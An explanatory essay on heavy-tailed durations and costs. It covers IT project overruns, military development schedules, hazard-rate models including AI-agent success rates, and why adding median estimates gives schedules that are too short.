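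In a lecture around 1920, David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, reportedly ranked three unsolved problems by how soon he expected a proof. He reportedly said that he hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But he thought nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

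The proofs came in the opposite order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the result about 2^√2 in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, and the Riemann hypothesis was not proved until 2026.

The story seems to rest on the memory of one listener, the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel. Constance Reid told it in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, about fifty years after the lecture. According to The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?*, Hilbert also supposedly said that if he woke up after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't sound like someone who expected a proof within his lifetime. Even if Siegel remembered correctly, a random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six, and people would be much less likely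 to repeat the story if Hilbert had got the order right.

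## Do engineering and research projects overrun with a heavy tail?

Mathematicians rarely set a deadline or budget for a conjecture, so data on conjectures can't show how far forecasts miss. Companies and governments often record both for their projects, and researchers have used these records to calculate overrun ratios. The largest study found a heavy tail in the cost overruns of information technology (IT) projects. There is less evidence on schedule overruns, and it suggests a lighter tail. In a small set of military development projects, which are closer to research, every project was late but none was extremely late.

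### How far IT projects go over budget

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, analysed 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran much further, by an average of 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule.

If these are simple averages, the sixth of projects that overran by an average of 200% added 33 percentage points (200% divided by six) to the overall average. The overall average was only 27%, so the other projects must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

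*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger sample of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies. The rest came from 29 firms that agreed to share their records, out of 367 the researchers contacted. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case, which was typically the "most likely" cost.

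The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio was 280, for a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

### Fitting the tail

A power law usually describes only the values above some cut-off x₀. Above the cut-off it is a Pareto distribution with x₀ as the smallest possible value and k as its exponent (the α of the earlier formula). For n projects in the tail with ratios x₁, x₂ and so on, the standard estimate is

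k = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀).

A few enormous ratios increase the sum and reduce k, which means a heavier tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried each possible cut-off and kept the one where the fitted curve was closest to the data. They got a cut-off of 2 and k = 1.3. (They report 2.3, because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger.)

The article said that 26.5% of the observations were in the tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that cost more than estimated. The tail contains 495 projects, or 10.6% of all 4,677 projects. The clarification did not change the fit.

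With k = 1.3, 41% of the projects that exceed a given ratio in the tail also exceed twice that ratio. The average ratio in the tail is 2 × 1.3/0.3, or 8.7. The projects in the tail, about a tenth of the total, therefore account for roughly half of the overall mean of 1.8.

In the main fit, k is above 1 but no higher than 2, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that the average cost overrun of IT projects doesn't exist, because k drops below 1 when they start the tail anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8.

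This doesn't follow, because whether the mean is infinite depends on how the curve behaves at arbitrarily large ratios, and k isn't below 1 for cut-offs above 18.8. Also, only around 100 projects have ratios above 7, so the standard error of k, which is about k/√n, is about 0.1. That makes it hard to tell a value slightly below 1 from one slightly above it.

### Power law or lognormal?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used a test from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). The test generates artificial datasets from the fitted curve and calculates what share fit the curve worse than the real data do. This share was 18% or 27% for the power law, depending on how they measured the fit, so they couldn't reject the power law. For a lognormal fitted to the ratios above 10, the share was only 2% or 3%.

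They also compared the power law directly with a lognormal, and the power law fit clearly better. However, they used all the ratios above 1 for this comparison, and the best power law for that range has k = 2.2. The result doesn't show that the much heavier tail with k = 1.3 fits the ratios above 2 better than a lognormal would.

Clauset and colleagues applied their methods to 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, including city populations, earthquakes and deaths in wars. The power law was plausible for 17, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24. They concluded that the two distributions are "extremely difficult" to tell apart without an extremely large dataset.

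The IT projects are an example of this difficulty. The table below shows how many of the 4,677 projects would exceed a given ratio under the fitted power law and under a lognormal. I chose the lognormal (μ = −1.37 and σ = 1.65) to agree with the power law at ratios of 2 and 10.

| Cost ratio above | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 495 | 495 |
| 5 | 150 | 167 |
| 10 | 61 | 61 |
| 20 | 25 | 19 |
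| 50 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

Up to a ratio of 20, the curves differ by little more than chance variation. At 1,000 they differ by a factor of more than 100, but the data contain no projects with ratios that high. At least two real projects had ratios above 200, which is evidence against this particular lognormal but not against lognormals in general. The one that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to ratios above 10 would put about 4% of those projects above 200.

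Flyvbjerg and colleagues also simulated a possible cause, in which an overrun in one of 300 components spreads to the components that depend on it. The simulated overruns passed their test for a power law with a score of 7%, but would have failed under the rule used by Clauset and colleagues, who reject a power law at 10% or less. The simulation also can't produce a ratio above 281, because no component can cost more than 281 times its budget.

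### Projects that nobody finished

The IT data leave out terminated projects, because organisations tend not to track their final performance. A project cancelled after spending three times its budget is a censored case, and leaving out such cases makes the tail look thinner, just as leaving out open conjectures does.

Leaving out cancelled projects could change the estimate of k a lot. Under the fitted power law, 61 projects have a ratio above 10. If sponsors had cancelled another 61 that would have ended up there, adding them back would give 122 projects above 10 out of 556 above 2. A power law through those two counts has k = 0.94, and its mean would be infinite if it held for all larger ratios. The 61 cancellations are hypothetical, but since the data could be missing projects like these, we can't tell from the finished projects alone whether k is above 1.

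### Do schedules have the same tail?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had estimated and actual schedules for 962 of the IT projects. The best-fitting power law for the ratio of actual to estimated duration had k = 2.3 above a ratio of 1.08. Under this fit, 20% of the projects that exceed a given ratio also exceed twice that ratio, compared with 41% for cost, and both the mean and the variance are finite.

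Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not report comparing schedule overruns with a lognormal distribution, and other data suggest that a lognormal may be enough to describe them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Little's study of 106 software projects at one company. The projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took about 6.7 times as long. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated time were lognormal. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues examined 180 construction schedules in *Activity delay patterns in project networks* (2023) and found that delays to individual activities were lognormal after they corrected for known risk factors.

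Software tasks seem to have a much heavier tail in Bernhardsson's analysis, *Why software projects take longer than you think*. The median ratio of actual to estimated time in his data was 1, and the mean was 1.81. The curve he fitted to the ratios had a 99th percentile of 32 and an infinite mean.

The infinite mean comes from the type of curve Bernhardsson used, and any data would have produced it. He assumed that the logarithm of each task's ratio follows a normal distribution, but that σ differs from task to task. With his assumption about how σ varies, the logarithms for all tasks together follow a Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law. The chance that the ratio exceeds x then falls like (ln x)^(−ν), where ν is a positive number estimated from the data. This falls more slowly than any negative power of x, so the mean is infinite for every value of ν.

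At the fitted 99.99th percentile, a task would take 55 million times its estimate, so one estimated at eight hours would take about 50,000 years. Bernhardsson suggests that some tasks are essentially impossible, but he calls this interpretation "hand wavy" and doubts that his dataset represents software development in general.

His model also shows how pooling can create a very heavy tail, since each task has a lognormal distribution and only the mixture has an infinite mean. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) raises a related problem for whole projects, because in its model the typical delay grows with the number of activities to the power 0.2. A project with 32 times as many activities therefore has twice the typical delay if their durations are similar. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for pooling by splitting their cost data by project size, type and duration. They found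 similar tails in every group but couldn't rule out unrecorded differences.

*A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes 10,266 task estimates by 22 developers at one software company. The data are similar to Bernhardsson's and may be the same. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours of work on average, while those estimated at 100 hours took only 63.

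About a fifth of the tasks were still under development or had been cancelled when the company supplied the data. Developers often left finished tasks at an earlier status, and the company cancelled large placeholder tasks after splitting them into smaller ones, so some of these tasks weren't failures. Even so, the missing tasks make it risky to draw conclusions about the tail.

### Military development projects

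Marshall and Meckling (1962) of the RAND Corporation, in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, studied projects closer to research. They had schedule data for ten weapon systems, whose ratios of actual to predicted development time were 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. The average delay was two years.

The ten cases show no sign of a heavy tail, though ten are too few to rule one out. Their mean and median are both about 1.5. All ten systems were late, which would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if the predictions had been calibrated medians and the errors independent. The IT projects show the opposite pattern, with a median cost close to the estimate and a few very large overruns. So consistent lateness and a heavy tail can each occur without the other.

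Marshall and Meckling blamed the optimism partly on incentives, because contractors wanted to win approval and the contracts imposed little penalty for underestimating. Marshall and Meckling also described work that the original plans had left out. A guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds ended up weighing a ton, and a programme that planned for 15 test articles needed 45. They believed that such changes caused most of the error in cost estimates, and that mistakes in pricing a fixed design caused relatively little.

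For the 22 systems with production cost data, the raw ratio of the latest available estimate to the earliest averaged 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose ratio was 57.6. Two analysts then adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of units ordered, since smaller orders raise the cost of each unit. The missile's ratio fell to 14.7 in one set of adjustments and 6.4 in the other, so much of the most extreme overrun came from comparing estimates for different numbers of units.

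Technical experts also classified the systems by how large an advance each one attempted:

| Technical advance | Mean cost ratio, first analyst | Mean cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 5.0 | 3.4 |

This suggests that research would overrun by even more, but Marshall and Meckling deliberately excluded basic research and exploratory work such as developing the first jet engine. The systems they studied mostly combined ideas that had already been tested.

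### If the tail is only lognormal

Most of the practical conclusions about IT costs would still hold if the cost ratios followed a lognormal instead of a power law. The median of 1.0, the mean of 1.8 and the 495 projects that cost more than double their estimates are observations that don't depend on any fitted curve. A lognormal is also heavy-tailed, so the largest overrun so far would still be a poor upper limit for the next one. In a sample ten times the size, the largest ratio would typically be about six times as large under the fitted power law and about 2.6 times as large under the lognormal in the table.

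The claims about an infinite mean or variance would not hold. The average cost of past projects would then be a meaningful forecast of the average future cost, but a forecaster would need a very large reference class to estimate that average accurately. The standard deviation of the 4,677 cost ratios was 8.5. If that is close to the true value, the average of 50 projects has a standard error of 8.5/√50, or 1.2, compared with a mean of 1.8. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 2,200 projects.

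## What would make solution times heavy-tailed?

The data on conjectures and projects are too sparse to show what kind of tail they have, so this section considers which processes would produce a heavy one. The simplest is variation in difficulty. Even if each problem's chance of being solved in a given year stays constant, the problems that remain open for decades will mostly be the hard ones, so the average chance among the problems still open falls over time. Unlucky early choices and uncertainties that multiply together can also produce very long solution times. But if the effort people put into a problem grows exponentially over time, a heavy tail in the work it needs can become a thin tail in calendar years.

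### Uncertainties that multiply

Suppose the time to prove a theorem is the number of cases, times the number of attempts per case, times the weeks per attempt. If each is twice as large as expected, the proof takes eight times as long as expected. Subproblems that generate further subproblems can multiply the work similarly.

If a solution time is the product of many factors, its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms. When those logarithms are independent and similar in size, their sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so the time is approximately lognormal. Lorenz (2017) gives this as the reason lognormals arise in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*.

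For example, suppose four independent factors each double or halve the expected time with equal chance:

| Actual time divided by expected time | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6.25% |
| 1/4 | 25% |
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 16 | 6.25% |

The median is 1 and the mean is 2.4. If the project instead had four equal stages, each taking half or twice its planned time, the stage times would add. The total would be at most twice the plan, and its mean would be 1.25 times the plan.

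Even the multiplied times can't exceed 16 times the expected time, so they aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its far end, so multiplication is a good reason to expect a lognormal to fit typical projects but a weaker reason to trust it for problems that last for centuries.

### Easy and hard problems in one list

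A list of 100 open problems might contain fifty easy ones, each with a 20% chance of being solved in any year while it is open, and fifty hard ones, each with a 1% chance. The average hazard in the first year would be 10.5%. After ten years, about 5 easy problems and 45 hard ones would still be open, and the average hazard would have dropped to 3%. It would have dropped because mathematicians had solved most of the easy problems, even though no problem had become harder.

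This list isn't heavy-tailed, because the hazard never falls below 1%. In general, if every problem has a hazard of at least some λ above zero, the share still open at time t is at most e^(−λt). So a mixture of constant hazards is heavy-tailed only if it includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

The gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe such a mixture. With shape a and rate b, the average hazard is a/b, and the density of problems with hazard λ is

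b^a · λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ) / Γ(a),

where Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total equal 1. A problem with hazard λ is still open after time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the problems gives

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · b^a · λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ) / Γ(a) dλ,

with λ running from zero to infinity. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+t)λ), so the integrand looks like a gamma density with rate b + t instead of b. That density would need (b + t)^a in front where the formula has b^a, so the integral is

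S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The hazard, −S′(t)/S(t), is a/(b + t), which falls as t grows. The expected remaining time for a problem still open at time t is the integral of S(u)/S(t) over all u > t. This equals (b + t)/(a − 1) if a > 1 and is infinite otherwise.

With a = 2 and b = 20 years, the results are:

| Years without success | Still open | Hazard per year | Expected further wait | Median further wait |
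|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 20 years | 8 years |
| 20 | 25% | 5% | 40 years | 17 years |
| 80 | 4% | 2% | 100 years | 41 years |
| 180 | 1% | 1% | 200 years | 83 years |

A forecaster who expected to wait 20 years and has already waited 20 should now expect to wait another 40.

The same formulas apply to a single problem whose hazard the forecaster doesn't know. Each year without success is evidence that the hazard is low. Laplace's rule, which Sempere used to forecast solutions to conjectures, gives the same survival function as setting a = 1 and b = 1 year. The expected wait under that rule is infinite from the start.

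### Does the hazard fall within a task or only across tasks?

The falling hazard in the table comes entirely from mixing easier and harder problems. A hazard could also fall because the work on each problem gets safer or easier as it goes on, and a survival curve alone can't distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity arises in a recent debate about AI agents, where the hazard is the chance of failing rather than of finding a solution.

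METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tests agents on tasks and records how long humans need to do them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. We'd expect this pattern if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

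Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He warned in a footnote that if some tasks were harder per minute than others, averaging them would make the hazard appear to fall.

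*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted the success rates with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where k below 1 means the hazard falls over time. The fit gave k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates can make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works, even when its hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. If each kind of task has its own constant hazard, doubling the task length squares the success rates to 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%. A single constant hazard across all tasks would have given 25%.

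Running the agent twice on each task can separate the two explanations. In this example, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 81% of the time on the easier half and 1% on the harder half, again an average of 41%. With constant hazards, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance of one success on a task twice as long. If the hazard fell within tasks, two successes would be less likely than one success on the longer task.

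Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. The hazard seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. In the newer release, it did not seem to rise for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human times.

The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the hazard will seem to rise. So the results are a good reason not to infer that the hazard falls within tasks, but they don't show whether it rises, falls or stays constant.

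Epoch's repeated attempts on Erdős problems showed clearly large differences between problems. These attempts are the closest thing we have to rerunning history to see how long a conjecture would take to solve a second time.

### Searches that go wrong early

Solution times can also vary enormously for a single problem. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied programs that build a solution one choice at a time and backtrack at dead ends. One test problem was to complete a partly filled 11 × 11 grid so that each of 11 symbols appears once in every row and column. The program broke ties between equally promising choices at random, and they ran it on the same grid 10,000 times.

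Half of the runs backtracked at most once, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The tail followed a power law with an exponent of 0.47, and the exponents for seven other combinations of problem and program were between 0.10 and 0.67. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. This is only an approximation, because a real search must eventually run out of possibilities, but these searches were so large that the programs hardly ever reached that limit.

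Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few choices largely determine the rest. If the program gets one of these wrong early, it may try an enormous number of combinations of the others before it goes back and corrects the mistake.

This can produce a power law. Suppose a mistake one level deeper is half as likely but takes four times as long to escape. The chance of a search longer than 4^d is then 2^(−d). Since 2 is the square root of 4, S(t) = t^(−1/2), a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The mean is infinite because each level adds twice as much to the expected time as the level before it.

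The remedy is to stop after a fixed number of backtracks, c, and start again with new random choices. If each run has probability q of failing to finish within c backtracks, the chance of n failures in a row is qⁿ. This falls exponentially with total time, so the heavy tail disappears. On a 20 × 20 grid, the program failed about 70% of the time when it had 300 backtracks in a single run, and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted after every four backtracks.

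The cutoff has to suit the problem. On a delivery-planning problem, the search took an average of 1,861 backtracks with a cutoff of 16, but more than 300,000 with a cutoff of 2 or 128,000. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) describes a problem on which restarts made every search method worse.

Several independent groups working on a problem at once have a similar effect. If each group's time has a power-law tail with exponent α, the time until the first of n groups succeeds has exponent nα. If α is 0.47, three groups would raise the exponent to 1.4, which gives a finite mean. This only works if the groups make different early choices. If they all learned the same approach and are all trying to prove a false statement, another such group helps very little.

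Restarting also can't help if the problem itself is hard, as in the gamma mixture, because every new attempt has the same low hazard. The researcher can still switch to another problem. Bernhardsson's *σ-driven project management* models this choice for projects with lognormal times, equal value and no feedback until they finish. His rule is to give up at 320% of the original estimate when σ is 1.0, by which point 88% of projects are finished, and at 72% when σ is 1.4, by which point 41% are finished.

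His rule sets time limits that are too long, because it values a new project as if it would always use its whole limit, when some projects finish early. By my calculation, the limits that finish the most projects per year are about 170% and 50% of the estimate. Either way, a manager who follows such a rule will abandon many projects that would have succeeded.

### When nobody knows the scale of the problem

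Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty we can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that a problem needs some fixed but unknown amount of work, and suggests a log-uniform prior for it. This spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the amount, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time people have done z units of work is

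ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 1 and 10,000 person-years. There is a 25% chance that it needs 1 to 10, a 25% chance that it needs 10 to 100, and so on. As estimated before work starts, each doubling of effort within the range adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The median is 100 person-years and the mean is about 1,090.

The forecast has to change as work continues without success. After 100 person-years, only the upper half of the range (on a log scale) is left, so the next doubling of effort has a 15% chance of success. The chance of success in the next person-year is 1/(z · ln(y/z)), where z is the effort so far and y is the top of the range. That is 0.22% at 100 person-years and 0.04% at 1,000. With a Pareto distribution, the chance is α/z, which falls in much the same way.

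A log-uniform distribution isn't heavy-tailed, because it stops at y. The hazard rises again as z approaches y, since the forecaster has assumed that the problem can't need more than y. If she chose y too low, this will make her confident that a solution is near when she should be doubting her assumption.

The prior also describes the forecaster's uncertainty, which may not match how difficulties vary in the world. Cotton-Barratt points out that it works badly when we know something about the work. If a project includes a routine part that takes 1,000 person-years, it can't succeed with less work than that. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 person-years, many of the plausible outcomes will cluster around that figure.

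### More effort and better tools

So far the amount of work done each year has been constant. Now suppose it grows by 2% a year. In the gamma mixture we then replace t with the total work done, measured in years at the starting rate. After t years this is (e^(0.02t) − 1)/0.02. With a = 2 and b = 20, as before:

| Years open | Still open, constant effort | Still open, growing effort | Hazard, constant effort | Hazard, growing effort |
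|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 20% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.35% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 0.005% | 0.9% | 4.0% |

If effort grows, the hazard settles at *a* times the growth rate, or 4% per year, and the tail in calendar years becomes exponential, though the amount of work the problems need still has a power-law tail. If people lose interest in old problems and effort shrinks, the tail in calendar years gets heavier.

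A tool that makes all work ten times faster moves every solution earlier but leaves the exponent of a power law unchanged, while a tool that prevents the longest searches can change the exponent. On the delivery-planning problem, Gomes and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.36 for one program and 0.67 for another that learned from its dead ends, so the second had a thinner tail. A stronger method for ruling out impossible choices removed the heavy tail on small grids, but the tail came back on 30 × 30 grids. Better tools may therefore thin the tail only until researchers move on to larger problems.

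Growing effort could also explain why an exponential with a hazard of about 1% a year fits the conjecture data well. If the effort on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, a gamma mixture with a = 0.5 would eventually produce that hazard, even though the average work needed would be infinite. But the number of conjectures may have grown about as fast as the number of mathematicians, so the effort per conjecture may have hardly grown. In that case, a constant hazard would suggest that the conjectures differ much less in difficulty. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many hours mathematicians spent on each conjecture, which nobody has recorded.

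## Why does adding up median estimates give too short a schedule?

Adding up correct median estimates for each step of a project usually gives a date that the project will probably miss, if the step times are right-skewed and independent of one another. This is because a step that goes badly can lose far more time than a step that goes well can save.

### Only means add

Suppose a step takes 1, 2 or 6 months, each with a chance of one third. Its median is 2 months and its mean is 3. A project with two such steps, one after the other, has nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 months. The mean of these totals is 6 months, the sum of the two means. But their median is 7 months, while the two medians add up to only 4. The project takes 4 months or less in four cases out of nine.

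For any two times X and Y with finite means,

E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y),

whatever their distributions look like and whether or not they are independent. Medians and modes (most likely values) have no such rule. They add in special cases, for example when the times are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak at its centre, because the median, mode and mean are then the same number.

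Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* gives an example without a heavy tail. A project has ten software tasks, each of which takes at least 10 hours, most likely 15, and 20 on average, and the chance of longer times falls off roughly exponentially. The project has a 99% chance of exceeding 150 hours, the sum of the most likely values, and an 80% chance of exceeding 180 hours, roughly the sum of the medians.

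### Ten steps in sequence

Suppose a project has ten independent steps done in sequence, and the time for each is lognormal with a median of 1 month and a σ of 1. The medians add up to 10 months. The mean time for each step is e^(1/2), or about 1.65 months, so the expected total is about 16.5 months.

Finding the median total is harder, because the sum of lognormals has no simple formula. The usual shortcut is the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Each step has a variance of e(e − 1), or 4.67, so the total has a variance of 46.7. The matching lognormal has

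σ² = ln(1 + 46.7/16.49²) = 0.16 and μ = ln 16.49 − 0.16/2 = 2.72.

Its median is e^2.72, or about 15 months, and it gives a 14.5% chance of finishing within 10 months.

*Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) describes this method as effective near the centre of the distribution. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) reports that it can be quite inaccurate in the tails when there are few steps or their times vary widely. Finishing within 10 months is somewhat into the left tail, so the estimate is worth checking. A saddlepoint approximation, which is more accurate there, gives about 13%, so the chance is roughly one in seven by either method.

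The same approximation shows what happens to the other numbers a planner might add:

| Estimate for each step | One step | Sum over ten steps | Correct value for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.28 months | 2.8 months | about 9 months |
| Mode | 0.37 months | 3.7 months | about 13 months |
| Median | 1 month | 10 months | about 15 months |
| Mean | 1.65 months | 16.5 months | 16.5 months |
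| 90th percentile | 3.6 months | 36 months | about 25 months |

The size of the gap depends heavily on σ, because the expected total is 10 × e^(σ²/2). That is 11.3 months if σ is 0.5 and 74 months if σ is 2. More steps also make a late finish more likely. If σ is 1 and there are fifty steps instead of ten, long and short steps average out more, so the total is usually proportionally closer to its mean of 82 months. The chance of finishing within 50 months, the sum of the medians, is then under 1%.

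The blog post *Task estimation* gives some evidence that σ = 1 is realistic. It describes a software team whose estimates were almost exactly the medians of their actual times. Those times had a σ of 1 and a mean about 1.6 times the estimate. The company's data are private, so nobody else can check this.

In the example, the median total is about 1.5 times the plan. That is also the median ratio of actual to predicted time for the ten weapon systems that Marshall and Meckling studied, all of which were late. If those systems had been like the ten-step project, the chance of all ten being late would have been between 20% and 25%. So adding up medians could have produced delays of that size even without optimism about the individual steps. But optimism or work missing from the plans would produce the same ratios, and Marshall and Meckling had direct evidence of missing work.

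### What do planners add in practice?

Most planners probably don't add medians. A survey reported by Jørgensen, in *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, asked software professionals what they had meant by the estimates they had just given:

| Meaning of the estimate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Hours needed if there are almost no major problems | 37% |
| Most likely hours | 27% |
| Median hours | 5% |
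| Hours they are unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Don't know, gut feeling or other | 22% |

Asking people for a "likely" duration probably won't get a median either. In six studies, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, in *What is a “likely” amount?*, found that people use the word for the most likely value (the mode) of a quantity such as cost, even if that value has a small probability. For right-skewed times, the mode is usually below the median, so adding modes gives an even shorter total than adding medians.

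Jørgensen also examined estimates from 44 software companies and found that 32 added up a single number for each part. Six gave three numbers for each part (such as best case, most likely and worst case), but only two of those six calculated means and added them.

Jørgensen estimated the size of this effect from the overrun ratios of 42 software projects and 440 smaller tasks. The most common ratio was about 1 in both sets, but the mean was 1.42 for the projects and 1.16 for the tasks. He concluded that a company adding most likely values should expect overruns of 42% for projects like these and 16% for the tasks from the addition alone. This assumes that the estimates really were most likely values and that the long overruns were bad luck. If planners sometimes forgot part of the work, those omissions account for some of the 42%. Jørgensen also points out that adding most likely values within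 each project could have caused the skew in the ratios.

*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a project that is better evidence, because we can compare its individual tasks with the total. Of its 443 tasks, 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. Yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. Although most of the tasks weren't late, the project overran because the late tasks lost more hours than the early ones saved.

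### When summing gives too long a total

In *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) ran four studies to test whether people add estimates they shouldn't. In Studies 1 and 2, professionals with estimation experience gave total times inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks. In Study 3, they traced the inconsistency to improper addition, and Study 4 suggested that people make the same mistake with uncertain quantities in general. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call this the summation fallacy.

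Study 3 also showed that the fallacy can produce overestimates and ranges that are far too wide. In the ten-step example, someone who wants a 90% chance of finishing on time might estimate the time needed for a 90% chance of finishing each step, then add up the estimates to get 36 months. But the ten steps are very unlikely to go that badly together, so the 36-month plan has only about a 2% chance of running late, and 25 months would have been enough for a 90% chance of success. Adding up the low ends as well gives a range of 2.8 to 36 months, when the correct range is about 9 to 25.

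Whether the total is too short or too long therefore depends on which estimates the planner adds. Planners who put a generous safety margin on every step can easily get a total that is too long. If real projects are usually late, their planners are probably adding numbers closer to the median or the mode, or leaving out work. The four studies are good evidence that professionals make this mistake, but they don't show how much of real projects' lateness comes from it.

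### Steps in parallel

Suppose five independent steps start at the same time and the project ends when the last one finishes. Each step has the same lognormal time as before, with a median of 1 month and σ of 1. A schedule based on the medians would be 1 month long, but the chance that all five steps finish by then is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

If one step has a chance F(t) of finishing by time t, then n independent steps like it have a chance F(t)ⁿ of all finishing by then. The median time for all five steps to finish is the t at which F(t)⁵ = 0.5, which requires F(t) = 0.871. For this lognormal, t is e^1.13, or about 3.1 months.

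Even if each step's time were symmetric around 1 month, the chance that all five finish within 1 month would still be 1 in 32, so the problem doesn't depend on skew. With skewed times, using means instead of medians doesn't solve it, because the chance that all five steps finish within their mean of 1.65 months is only 16%.

Schedulers call this merge bias. It is a known weakness of PERT (the Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a scheduling method from the 1950s. Schedulers using PERT estimate a mean time for each activity, find the path through the project with the longest total, and use that total as the expected duration. This leaves out the chance that another path will take longer.

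Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, simulated a project with three identical paths of five activities each. The planned durations on each path added up to 17 days, but PERT gave an expected duration of 21 days. In the simulation, a single path took 21 days on average and the whole project took 24. The plan was therefore seven days too short on average. The skewed activities on each path account for four of those days, and the merging of paths accounts for the other three. Each path had about a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, so all three together had about a 9% chance (0.45³).

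The bias is largest when several paths have similar means and large variances, according to *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*. The paper gives a real example in which a manager's chances of finishing on time looked very good but were actually very poor. If one path is much longer than the others, it nearly always determines the finish date, so the bias is small.

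*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US government audit office's (GAO's) scheduling guide, describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 activities all being finished. If the activities had been independent and each had a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance of an on-time delivery would have been about 5%, rising to 56% if each had a 99% chance. The programme's review had identified only one risk, although the schedule had 3,920 activities left.

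### When steps go wrong together

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. The same team may work on all of them, or they may all rely on a technology that turns out to be harder than expected.

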